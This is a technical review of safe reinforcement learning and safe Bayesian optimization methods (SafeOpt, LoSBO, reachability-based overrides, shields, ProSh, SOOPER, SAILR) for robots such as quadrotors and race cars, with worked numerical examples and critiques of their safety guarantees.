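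| How they set $\beta_t$ | Runs with at least one unsafe test |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated from the true norm, 10 | 0 |
| Calculated from a wrong norm, 2.5 | 1,338 |

In the last two rows, the permitted failure probability was 1 per cent, so the wrong norm led to about 13 times as many failures as the theory allows. The results show that either mistake is enough to make SafeOpt unsafe, even when every other assumption holds. They do not indicate how often it would fail on a real machine, because all the runs used the same function.

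A fixed factor has worked in real applications, as Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge. But finding a suitable factor by trial and error involves making errors, and SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one error is unacceptable. Calculating the factor correctly requires $B$, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive $B$ from what engineers normally know about a machine. A very high guess for $B$ makes the ranges so wide that SafeOpt can get stuck at its starting point.

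The same objection applies to ActSafe and to Vignola and colleagues' algorithm. Both assume a known bound on this norm, but for the function describing the robot's movements rather than a score. Their neural network versions don't use this bound. They estimate uncertainty from how much several networks disagree, which may fail if all the networks make the same mistake.

### LoSBO: safety without the Gaussian process

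Fiedler and colleagues' remedy is to stop using the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), admits a setting $x$ after a measurement $y$ at setting $x'$ if

$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. The true score at $x'$ is at least $y - E$, and the score can fall by at most $L$ per unit from there, so every setting that passes this test is safe. The result is certain and not just very probable. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to test next, but a poor choice of $\beta_t$ can now only waste tests.

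Suppose measurements in the worked example can be wrong by up to 0.3 points. After the score of 6 at setting 10, LoSBO would allow settings up to $5.7/3 = 1.9$ steps away, so the drone could try settings 9 and 11 but not setting 8, where the near-failure occurred.

In simulations on several types of function, LoSBO found better settings than SafeOpt did with correctly calculated ranges. Fiedler and colleagues have no proof that LoSBO always explores enough, and they suspect it could get stuck in unusual cases, though they never saw this happen. They also developed a version that works without a grid, for problems with more parameters. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to car controllers.

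LoSBO still needs $L$ and $E$. Engineers find them easier to interpret than a norm, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating $L$ from tests on the machine doesn't solve the problem, because those tests would already have to be safe. If $L$ is too low, LoSBO can admit unsafe settings. The error bound $E$ can also be wrong. Under many models of measurement noise, including the normal distribution, the error has no upper limit.

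### Good policies that stay out of reach

Even with correct bounds, the agent may never find the best setting or policy. Suppose that setting 7 in the example scores −1 and setting 3 scores 10. This is consistent with the limit of 3 points per step, and setting 3 would be better than anything the drone has tried. To reach setting 3, SafeOpt would have to certify a setting beyond 7 as safe without testing 7. The nearest is setting 6, which is two steps from setting 8, so setting 8 would need a score of at least 6 to certify it. Setting 8 scores only 0.5, and more tests cannot change its score.

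The theorems therefore guarantee only the best result within reach. Vignola and colleagues count a policy as within reach if a continuous path of policies connects it to a safe starting policy, and every policy on the path keeps its expected cost below the budget by a certain margin. The margin covers the errors from limited data and a limited number of sampled models.

Because of this margin, a policy can be out of reach even when every step towards it is safe. If the budget is 10 and the path includes a policy with an expected cost of 9.5, an algorithm that needs a margin of 1 may be unable to get past that policy. More data and more sampled models reduce the margin and can open such a path, but they don't help if the path goes through policies that are actually unsafe.

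If the engineer already knows a safe setting on the far side of the gap, SafeOpt can include it in the starting set and explore from both places. Other methods compute the safe set from a physical model, so they do not depend on an unbroken chain of measurements. Fiedler and colleagues also mention GoSafe (2021), which can bring in a backup controller during a test. Where a few crashes would do no lasting damage, they recommend a crash-tolerant algorithm instead of SafeOpt, because such an algorithm can explore more aggressively and may find a better policy.

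## A quadrotor that shrinks its safe set when its model proves wrong

SafeOpt extends its safe set from one measured setting to the next. An engineer with a rough physical model of a machine can instead calculate a safe set before the first test, but the set is only as good as the model. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues calculate such a set for a learning robot, check the model against the robot's measurements as it moves, and recalculate the set as data come in. They tested this on small quadrotors learning to fly close to the ground. In one flight the computed set was too large, and the system replaced it with a smaller one before the quadrotor could crash.

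### A game against the worst disturbance

The model describes how the machine responds to its controls. Everything it leaves out, such as wind or a badly measured motor, counts as a disturbance, and the engineer assumes a range for it. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, then finds every state from which some control avoids failure against the worst disturbance in that range. It treats the problem as a game between the controller and the disturbance:

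$$V(x) = \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\,\Big[\min_{t\ge 0}\; l(x_t)\Big].$$

Here $l$ is the distance to the nearest failure, negative once the machine has failed, and $x_t$ is the machine's state at time $t$ after starting from $x$. The control $u$ and the disturbance $d$ can both react to the machine's motion. The safety value $V(x)$ is the smallest value $l$ will ever take if the control is optimal and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. The safe set contains all states where $V$ is at least zero. States where $l$ is positive but $V$ is negative are the ones Hans and colleagues call supercritical.

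To calculate $V$, a computer lays a grid over all possible states and starts with $V = l$ at every point. It then lowers the value at any point from which the worst disturbance can push the machine towards a point with a lower value, and repeats this until the values stop changing.

For a vehicle driving towards a wall, the answer fits in one line. If the vehicle can always brake at 2 metres per second squared or more, then

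$$V = x - \frac{v^2}{2\times 2},$$

where $x$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed. At 4 metres per second the vehicle needs 4 metres to stop. The learner may do anything while $V$ is positive. When $V$ reaches zero, an override replaces the learner's action with the one that raises $V$ fastest, which here means full braking. SAFER's emergency brake relies on a similar stopping distance, but reachability also covers machines that can climb, turn or swerve. The override works with any learning algorithm.

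### When the assumed range is too narrow

Suppose the engineer measured braking of 2.2 metres per second squared on flat ground and allowed for disturbances of up to 0.2 either way. The vehicle then meets a downhill slope of about 6 per cent, which reduces its braking by 0.6 to 1.6. From 4 metres per second it now needs 5 metres to stop. An override that started braking 4 metres from the wall would let the vehicle hit it at 1.8 metres per second.

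Fisac and colleagues' system can detect the slope earlier than that. It compares the quadrotor's actual acceleration with the model's prediction and treats the difference as a measurement of the disturbance. As in SafeOpt, a Gaussian process uses these measurements to estimate the disturbance at every state and the uncertainty of each estimate. When the system calculates a safe set, it assumes that the disturbance at any given state lies within a range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing it. As new measurements arrive, the system recalculates the probability that the disturbance at the current state is within the assumed range.

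The table shows this confidence for the vehicle, assuming the original range was a 95 per cent range. For simplicity, the calculation keeps the spread of the estimate fixed, as Fisac and colleagues did in their experiments.

| Estimated braking (m/s²) | Confidence in the assumed range |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 95% |
| 2.1 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 50% |
| 1.9 | 16% |

If confidence falls below the designer's chosen threshold, the override takes control even when $V$ is well above zero. With a threshold of 70 per cent, it would act while the estimate was still slightly above 2.0. The slope also speeds up a coasting vehicle, so the system can detect it before the vehicle brakes. If the override starts when the vehicle is 5.5 metres from the wall and moving at 4 metres per second, the vehicle stops half a metre from the wall. The learner regains control if confidence recovers and $V$ is still positive.

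The early override helps even though the system still calculates $V$ from the wrong model, because the vehicle started with a reserve of 1.5 metres and $V$ falls by 20 centimetres for every metre of braking on the slope. Fisac and colleagues also prove a stronger result for models that are wrong only in some places. If the assumed range holds at every state where $V$ has a certain value, the override can keep $V$ from dropping below that value. Suppose the slope begins 3 metres from the wall. All states with $V = 3$ then lie on flat ground, so an override at that value stops the vehicle before the slope.

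Meanwhile, the system recalculates the safe set. If the data leave almost no doubt that the quadrotor brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, the set excludes every state at 4 metres per second with less than 5 metres to go. At 6 metres per second, the required distance rises from 9 metres to 11.25, although the quadrotor has never tried to stop from that speed on the slope. This extrapolation assumes that the slope has the same effect at both speeds.

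Shrinking the safe set does not help a vehicle that is already outside the new one. A vehicle travelling at 4 metres per second, 4.5 metres from the wall, is inside the old set but cannot stop in time. Recalculating the set typically takes seconds or minutes, so the early override has to protect the vehicle until the new set is ready.

### Three flights near the floor

In the experiments, the quadrotor had to stay between the floor and a ceiling 2.8 metres up. A separate controller kept it level, so the model needed only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed. A motion-capture system measured both.

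For the first flight, Fisac and colleagues set all the learner's parameters to zero and gave it control in mid-air. The learner had to alternate between hovering at 1.5 metres and at 0.1 metres. At first it applied no thrust, so the quadrotor fell until it reached the edge of the safe set, where the override commanded full thrust and stopped it just above the ground. For a while the quadrotor stayed near the edge as control switched between the learner and the override. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target heights. The override then acted only during steep descents. The quadrotor never crashed. On this flight, the system used a fixed disturbance range of ±1.5 metres per second squared and neither checked nor updated the model.

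The second flight added both. It began with the same wide range and a hand-tuned controller. After 10 seconds, the system fitted a Gaussian process to the data and took about 2 seconds to calculate a new safe set, which proved too large. The measured disturbances soon approached the limits of the new range, confidence fell, and the override repeatedly kept the quadrotor away from the ground. The system then used the first 20 seconds of data to calculate a third set, sized between the first two. After that, low confidence triggered no more overrides.

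The quadrotor only had to fly close enough to the doubtful region to measure a discrepancy, without testing whether the oversized set would lead to a crash. But the error came from the Gaussian process, the same statistical method that was supposed to keep the set safe. Its assumptions about smoothness and noise had been fitted to a few seconds of data, and its 95 per cent range was too narrow near the floor. Fiedler and colleagues' criticism of uncertain smoothness assumptions in SafeOpt also applies here, although this system had a second check that caught the error.

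In the third test, a lighter quadrotor followed a slow up-and-down path, and the system assumed a disturbance range of ±2 metres per second squared. After about 45 seconds, the researchers switched on a fan on the floor, angled slightly upwards, so that its effect grew as the quadrotor descended. With the confidence check, the override kept the quadrotor out of the disturbed air for the rest of the flight. Without it, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly, even with the ordinary override at the edge of the safe set. The system did not recalculate the set in this test, so the earlier override alone accounts for the difference.

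Fisac and colleagues show one flight for each condition, which demonstrates the mechanism but gives no failure rate. The fan's effect also increased gradually, which suited the method. A sudden disturbance just above the floor would have left the quadrotor less time to react.

The guarantee behind the confidence check is also weaker than the one for a correct model. The stronger proof requires the probability that the assumed range holds at every state with some given value of $V$. The numerical methods available could handle only about 25 points at a time, so the flights used the probability at the current state alone. That probability measures how likely the override is to stop $V$ from falling at that moment, which is different from the chance that the quadrotor avoids a crash.

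Designers can choose a wider range, such as 99 per cent instead of 95. That reduces the risk that the quadrotor's behaviour will fall outside the range, but it also shrinks the safe set and may leave it empty.

### Updating the safe set faster

As with SafeOpt's grid of settings, each extra variable multiplies the number of grid points. Shih, Meier and Rai (2020), in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, cite a computation that took 3 days for a system with four state variables and call exact computation intractable beyond five. Fisac and colleagues point to methods that split a large system into loosely connected parts, but not every machine can be split this way.

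Shih and colleagues avoid the grid by checking only the state the robot is in. Before the robot starts its task, reinforcement learning in a simulator trains a safety policy that works for a range of possible masses or speeds. During the task, the system repeats three steps:

1. It estimates the uncertain quantity from the robot's movements and keeps a range of plausible values.
2. It simulates the safety policy from the current state for each value and records how close the robot comes to an obstacle.
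3. If the smallest distance is below a threshold, the safety policy takes over. Otherwise the robot may take any action.

Suppose an arm is holding an object that weighs between 1 and 2 kilograms. The safety policy takes over immediately if it would avoid an obstacle with a 1-kilogram object but hit it with a 2-kilogram one. When later movements show that the object weighs about 1.2 kilograms, the arm can move more freely. For a simulated car with three state variables, each safety check took 0.056 seconds. Shih and colleagues compare this with the roughly 2 seconds that Fisac and colleagues needed to compute a whole new safe set with only two state variables.

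They compared the method in simulation with a version that kept its first estimate. In each trial, the robot moved randomly whenever it seemed safe, except the quadrotor, which pushed downwards. The table gives the share of 200 trials without a collision when the robot started from difficult positions and the initial estimate had the larger of two errors.

| Robot | State variables | Fixed estimate | Updated estimate |
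|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link arm | 4 | 85% | 99.5% |
| Three-link arm | 6 | 27.5% | 39.5% |
| Three-link arm with damping | 6 | 64.5% | 87% |
| Quadrotor | 8 | 85% | 95% |

From random starting positions, where the robots seldom came near an obstacle, the two versions differed by at most 5 percentage points. The three-link arm still collided in most of the difficult trials. Its safety policy was probably at fault, since Shih and colleagues say damping improved the results by making a good policy easier to learn.

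Their proof holds only if the true value is one of the finite number that the system simulates, and it covers only a fixed time ahead. If mass can take any value in a range, the system tests closely spaced values and the guarantee no longer holds. The method does cover errors that depend on the robot's action, which Fisac and colleagues leave out of their main analysis. Worn brakes cause this kind of error because, unlike a slope, they affect the car only when the driver brakes.

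### Shields from logical rules

Some safety rules concern the order and timing of actions, which a distance to failure does not express well. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. A simple example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is $\Box(\neg\text{COLLIDE})$, which means "at every step, no collision". A program called a shield blocks any action that could lead to a breach.

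Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and learns which water levels save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while 0 to 1 litres per second flow out.

The shield comes from the same kind of game as the quadrotor's safe set. The environment picks the worst flow the model allows, the agent picks a valve setting, and the agent loses if it breaks a rule. If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It forbids only actions that could lead the agent to break a rule in some environment that fits the model.

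For this game the computer needs only a coarse model with a finite number of situations, 602 in the tank example. The model can therefore leave out details that don't affect the rules, such as the heater's energy use. But someone has to supply a model that covers everything the environment can do, and the shield does not revise it. If the valve can actually let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres may bring the level to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. If the model is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds and the shield gives no warning, whereas Fisac and colleagues' confidence check would at least detect the unexpected inflow.

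### Replacing the model with a learned critic

Engineers often have no such model. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces it with a safety critic that learns the lowest expected cost still achievable after each action. It also gives the agent a running safety budget. If the expected cost of the agent's intended mix of actions exceeds that budget, a shield blends in the action with the lowest estimated cost as a backup.

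Suppose 0.2 of the budget is left, and the expected cost is 0.5 for the agent's intended actions and 0.1 for the backup action. Ignoring discounting, the shield uses the backup action with probability 0.75, since $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. If new experience raises the backup action's estimated cost to 0.15, the probability rises to about 0.86. Higher cost estimates thus restrict the agent in a similar way to shrinking a safe set, although ProSh has no explicit safe set.

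The budget limits an average, so ProSh sometimes permits actions that a conventional shield would always block. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give an example with a budget of 0.5 and two actions, where one has a reward and a cost of 1 and the other has neither. The best policy within the budget chooses each action half the time. That may be acceptable if the cost measures wear on a machine, but not if a cost of 1 stands for an injury.

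They prove that the expected cost exceeds the starting budget by at most

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.1, the excess can reach 20, while the budgets in their experiments were 5 or 10. The guarantee therefore depends on a very accurate critic, and critics are least accurate early in training, when the agent most needs protection. A neural network's largest error is also hard to measure, because it may occur in a state the agent has never visited.

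Hamel-De le Court and colleagues ran ProSh three times on each of six simulated tasks. It stayed within the budget throughout training in two speed-limited running tasks and, after a few steps, in two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary. In the two tasks with hazards on the way to a goal, they say ProSh was much safer than most other methods but not consistently within the budget. PPO-Saute was the only method they rated as safe in those two tasks, and it earned hardly any reward.

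A critic can also evaluate each action separately. In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) train such a critic with a reward that increases with distance from danger and a large penalty for entering an unsafe state. Discounting would normally shrink the penalty for a distant failure, so they increase the penalty over the episode to compensate. In theory, every state from which failure is unavoidable then has a negative value. The filter lets the task policy act if the value of its action is above a threshold, and otherwise takes the safest action.

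With a perfect critic, the correct threshold is 0. In tests on a soft silicone limb that was not allowed to bend more than 30 degrees, Sue and colleagues needed a threshold of 90. They had trained the critic in a simulator whose predictions were off by about 15 degrees. The higher threshold kept the limb within its limit by shrinking the region in which the task policy could act. Fisac and colleagues' system makes this kind of adjustment from its own data, but Sue and colleagues had to choose the threshold themselves, which carries the same risk as choosing SafeOpt's factor by trial and error. They offer no guarantee for an imperfect critic.

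### A learner that depends on the override

An override also changes what the agent learns. In the first quadrotor flight, the override kept interrupting the learner near the floor, so the data from those moments showed little about how the learner's own commands would have worked. Fisac and colleagues say this slowed learning. Sue and colleagues warn that a task policy and a safety filter with conflicting aims may even reach a deadlock. For example, if the shortest route leads through a wall, the policy could keep steering toward it while the filter keeps steering away.

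Alshiekh and colleagues let the designer choose between two ways of recording the result when a shield replaces an action. The designer can credit the proposed action with the substitute's reward, as Recovery RL does, but this gives the agent no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. The designer can instead penalize the proposed action, so that the agent can learn it is unsafe without carrying it out, but the final policy may still choose it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the shield to stay active after training in both cases.

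ProSh makes the shield part of the policy it trains. The agent's neural network learns from the blended actions, including the share that goes to the backup action, so it can learn that proposing high-cost actions reduces its influence over what happens. But the network learns to do well with the shield in place, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove their cost limit only for the shielded policy.

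## SOOPER: a race car that improves on a safe policy and falls back to it

ProSh mixes a backup action into the agent's behaviour when its safety budget runs low. SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues developed at ETH Zurich, instead gives full control to the safe but slow baseline policy it started with. A task policy drives as long as the budget allows, then the baseline takes over for the rest of the episode. The task policy first tries riskier behaviour in a learned model of the environment, where a crash does no damage. On a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline's reward while staying within the safety budget.

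### Online cost tracking

At each step, the task policy proposes an action $a_t$, and SOOPER calculates

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{\tau} c(s_\tau,a_\tau) \;+\; \gamma^{t}\, Q_c^{\hat\pi}(s_t,a_t).$$

The sum is the cost incurred so far in the episode. $Q_c^{\hat\pi}$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes the proposed action and the baseline policy $\hat\pi$ acts from then on. If $\Phi_t$ is below the budget $d$, the agent takes the action, because the baseline could still take over at the next step and stay within the budget. Otherwise the baseline takes over immediately for the rest of the episode.

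Instead of searching for the worst plausible model, as ActSafe's theory requires, SOOPER uses its model's best prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty:

$$Q_c^{\hat\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\,\Big|\, s_0=s,\,a_0=a\right].$$

Here $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty about the next state after $n$ episodes, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Wendl and colleagues prove that this estimate is at least as high as the worst case when $\lambda$ is large enough.

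Suppose the race car has a budget of 10 and there is no discounting:

| Situation | Spent | Predicted cost | Uncertainty charge | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching a tyre | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 | Task policy |
| After brushing the tyre | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 | Baseline |
| Later episode, model more certain | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 | Task policy |
| Later episode, tyre more dangerous than predicted | 8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 11 | Baseline |

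The car has accumulated a cost of 6 and is expected to add another 3. The total of 9 is within the budget, so the task policy continues. The car then brushes a tyre, a near-failure that adds 2. The expected future cost is still 3, but the total would now be 11, which exceeds the budget. The agent therefore switches to the more cautious baseline at once, without retraining.

The data from the near-failure also improve the model. If they cut the uncertainty penalty from 2 to 0.5, the task policy may continue in a later episode even after a cost of 8 has accumulated. The data can also show that the tyre is harder to avoid than the model predicted, as in the last row, where the higher predicted cost cancels out the lower uncertainty.

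In the theory, the estimate can never rise like this. Each episode permanently rules out some models, so the worst case among the remaining models can only stay the same or improve. The check is therefore strictest in the first episode. This reasoning holds only if the original range of models includes the true one. Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor could detect that its assumed range was wrong and retreat, but SOOPER has no such test.

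### Taking risks inside a model

After each real episode, SOOPER adds the new data to its model, recalculates the pessimistic cost estimate and trains the task policy in simulated episodes, where the car can try to squeeze between two tyres thousands of times. A simulated episode ends as soon as the real car would have to hand control to the baseline. The task policy then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the baseline would earn from that point.

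Suppose one route earns 3 before a handover, after which the baseline would earn 4, and another route earns 5 without a handover. The first is worth 7 in the simulation, so the task policy chooses it. If it finds a third route that earns 8 without a handover, it switches to that one. The task policy learns to avoid the baseline only when it can do better on its own. Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can solve the simulated task because it has no separate cost constraint.

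When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the car and a cart balancing a pole kept incurring high costs. With the early endings, costs fell and the agent called on the baseline less often as training went on. Without them, the task policy never experiences a handover in simulation, so it isn't trained to avoid real ones.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, had also trained a policy to avoid danger inside a learned model, but without a baseline. When their simulated agent enters an unsafe state, it stays there and loses $C$ points at every step. They assume that an agent past the point of no return will fail within $H$ steps, and show that the best policy takes only safe actions if

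$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 10$, the penalty must exceed about 0.11 per step. In simulated walking and running tasks, their method earned competitive rewards with fewer violations than several methods that learn without a model. But the real agent first acts at random to collect data and then follows its policy with no check on its actions, so it can still fail where the model is wrong.

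### A bonus for unfamiliar situations

The best safe policy may at first look too dangerous to try. Suppose a direct route between the tyres has a true cost of 7, but the amount added for uncertainty raises the estimate to 12. With a budget of 10, the car cannot drive the whole route. It can learn more by driving the first few metres and then handing over to the safe policy, but this earns little reward, so an agent that only maximises reward may never do it.

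Where ActSafe has a separate exploration phase, SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward from the start. In the simulated episodes, the task policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\tilde r(s_t,a_t) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big)\right],$$

where $\tilde r$ is the task reward or, at a handover, the baseline's estimated value. The first weight, $\lambda_{\text{explore}}$, encourages the agent to look for better behaviour among the policies it may already use. The second, $\lambda_{\text{expand}}$, encourages it to collect data that would make more policies permissible. In practice the two act as a single number.

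Uncertainty makes the task policy more likely to choose an action, but also makes that action more likely to fail the safety check. The agent therefore tends to visit unfamiliar places only where the baseline can still safely take over. On the pole-balancing task, the agent explored too little with a small bonus and sacrificed too much reward with a large one. The size of the bonus mattered less in longer training runs.

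### Four assumptions and a safety theorem

The theory needs four assumptions:

- Random disturbances add Gaussian noise to the next state.
- Movement, reward, cost and the model's uncertainty change only gradually with the state and action, and the designer knows how fast they can change.
- The function that describes the car's movements has a known bound on its norm. SafeOpt needs the same kind of bound, which is hard to obtain.
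- The baseline stays within the budget under every model that is plausible before training. From every state, its true expected cost is also no higher than that of the best safe policy.

The last assumption is the most important, because SOOPER has no other fallback. Designers can try to meet it by training the baseline in a simulator under many variations of the dynamics, or on recorded data with a penalty for unfamiliar situations. A simulator that leaves out an important effect can still produce a baseline that is unsafe on the real machine.

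The safety theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J_c(\bar\pi_n, f) \le d \quad\text{for every episode } n = 1,\dots,N.$$

Here $f$ is the true environment, $\bar\pi_n$ is the combination of task policy, check and baseline, and $J_c$ is its expected discounted cost.

The proof seems to have a gap when chance affects the cost. Suppose the car's model is exact, the baseline would add a cost of 3 from the current position, and each attempt to squeeze past a tyre has a one-in-five chance of brushing it, which adds 2. If the car has already accumulated a cost of 6, the expected total for an attempt is $6 + 0.4 + 3 = 9.4$, so SOOPER allows it. If the car brushes the tyre, the baseline takes over and the episode ends with a cost of 11. If not, the accumulated cost is still 6 and the car may try again. Over up to four attempts, the chance of a brush is 59 per cent and the expected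 total is about 10.2, which exceeds the budget even though every attempt passed the check.

This happens because the car can take another risk after good luck but cannot undo the cost of bad luck. The proof limits the expected cost after a handover to the safe policy by the estimate from one step earlier. That estimate averages over good and bad luck, but handovers tend to follow bad luck, so the expected cost can be higher than the estimate. The problem disappears if chance has little effect on cost. Early in training, the cost added for uncertainty may also leave enough of the budget unused to cover the excess, but this reserve shrinks as the model improves.

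### How much reward the agent gives up

A second theorem limits the cumulative regret, which is the total reward the agent misses during training compared with the best safe policy $\pi_c^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi_c^*,f) - J_r(\bar\pi_n,f)\big) \le \mathcal{O}\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}\right).$$

$J_r$ is the expected reward per episode, and $\Gamma_{N\log N}$ measures how much the agent could learn about the environment from that much data. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, 100 times as many episodes would raise the limit on total regret only tenfold, so the limit on average regret per episode would fall to a tenth. In general, this limit on the average falls only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$.

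Unlike ActSafe's guarantee, which covers only the final policy, this theorem also covers the reward earned during training, but its constants can be very large. One depends on how random the baseline's actions are. For a car with steering and throttle values between −1 and 1, and a baseline whose actions have a standard deviation of 0.5, that constant is at least 3.5 million. The theorem shows that the agent eventually approaches the best policy, but with constants this large it doesn't give a useful estimate of how many episodes that takes.

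The second half of the fourth assumption matters because SOOPER can otherwise miss the best policy. Suppose that policy takes the car through a narrow gap at a total cost of 6. Halfway through, it has incurred a cost of 3 and will incur another 3, but the baseline handles narrow gaps badly and would incur 8 from the same position. That would bring the total to 11, so SOOPER hands over to the baseline even with a perfect model, and the car never completes the route. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases SOOPER finds only the best policy from which the baseline can always take over safely. SafeOpt has a similar limitation.

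### SAILR: a policy that learns to do without its backup

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, had already combined a backup policy with early endings in a method called SAILR. Its check compares the proposed action with what the backup policy $\mu$ would do:

$$\bar A(s,a) = \bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu).$$

$\bar Q$ is the estimated risk of failure if the agent takes an action and the backup acts afterwards. In SAILR, the backup intervenes if $\bar Q$ for the agent's proposed action exceeds $\bar Q$ for the backup's action by more than a threshold. If the threshold is 0.05 and the risks are 0.30 for the proposed action and 0.28 for the backup's, SAILR lets the agent act because the backup would hardly be safer. Recovery RL would intervene because it applies the threshold to the risk itself, and 0.30 exceeds 0.05.

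SAILR does not keep a running total of costs because, in the problems it addresses, the agent incurs no cost unless it fails, and failure ends the episode. A near-failure therefore does not make SAILR's check stricter for the rest of the episode.

When the backup intervenes, SAILR treats the episode as over and gives the task policy a reward of −1. In the earlier example with two routes, the route with a handover would then be worth $3 - 1 = 2$ instead of 7, so the task policy would choose the other route, which is worth 5. That choice loses reward as long as the backup is available. But SAILR aims to produce a policy that is safe without a backup, so it makes sense to penalize interventions.

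Wagener and colleagues prove that the final policy on its own is almost as safe as the backup. Its expected reward falls short of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P(\pi^*) + \varepsilon,$$

where $P(\pi^*)$ is the probability that SAILR would have overridden $\pi^*$, and $\varepsilon$ is the error left by the learning algorithm. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible total is 100. If SAILR would override the best policy in 1 per cent of cases, the first term is 2. At 50 per cent it is 100, and the guarantee says nothing. In their simulated robot tasks, SAILR had only a small fraction of the unsafe training episodes of standard methods.

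Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR finds the best policy only if interventions become rare, and that its theory gives no conditions under which they do. SOOPER's theory provides such conditions. Its safety theorem covers the learned policy only in combination with the baseline, so the guarantee holds after deployment only if the check keeps running.

### Five simulated tasks

Wendl and colleagues took their simulated tasks from existing benchmarks, including Safety Gym, and from a race-car simulator. They trained each baseline under one set of dynamics and then continued training under another:

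| Task | What the agent must avoid | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | Moving the cart too far to the side | Pole length, motor strength |
| Walk on two legs | Moving the joints too fast | Torso length, motor strength |
| Walk as a humanoid | Bending the joints too far | Friction, motor strength |
| Reach goals as a point robot | Hazard zones, collisions with vases | Strength of drive and steering |
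| Drive a race car to a goal | Obstacles, leaving the arena | Tyre grip, which the first simulator left out |

The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO (2020) and the primal-dual method, also called the Lagrangian method. CRPO improves reward while the estimated cost is within the budget and otherwise lowers the cost. Neither CRPO nor the primal-dual method guarantees safety during training. All four methods started from the same baseline, and each ran five times per task.

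SOOPER stayed within the budget in all five tasks. In each, it earned at least about as much reward as every other method that stayed within the budget. However, the cost estimates are averages over 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have gone well over budget.

CRPO combined with SOOPER's check was also safe, but it learned more slowly and collected less reward. The check therefore accounts for much of the safety, and ending simulated runs early helps the agent find better policies.

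Another test showed that a baseline can speed up learning as well as keep the robot safe. The point robot had learned to reach a goal zone of radius 0.3 and now had to reach one of radius 0.15. SOOPER learned the new task quickly with the old policy as its baseline. SAILR, which started from the same policy but used simple braking as its backup, also stayed safe but learned more slowly, probably because a stopped robot makes no progress towards the goal. Versions that learned the task policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, including one that could fall back on the old policy.

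SOOPER also stayed safe when the researchers disturbed every action by up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. This noise violated the theory's assumption, and the baselines had not been trained with it. Three point-robot baselines with different degrees of caution all led to safe training and good final policies. These tests suggest that SOOPER tolerates moderate departures from its assumptions as long as the baseline is cautious enough, but they do not show what happens with an unsafe baseline.

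### Images and recorded data

In another version of the pole task, the agent saw only three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. A network trained beforehand under different dynamics compressed the images into a short list of numbers, and SOOPER learned its model from those numbers. It came close to the best possible reward. Wendl and colleagues report on the project page that it was the only method in this test that kept to the constraint throughout training.

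A baseline can also come from recorded data alone. The researchers collected 2 million steps from the point-robot task and trained a cautious policy on them. They used a learning method that penalises model uncertainty, to discourage the policy from relying on behaviour the data did not cover. Starting from this baseline, SOOPER outperformed the other methods and remained safe. But 2 million steps is a lot of data to collect safely on a physical robot.

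### A race car and three tyres

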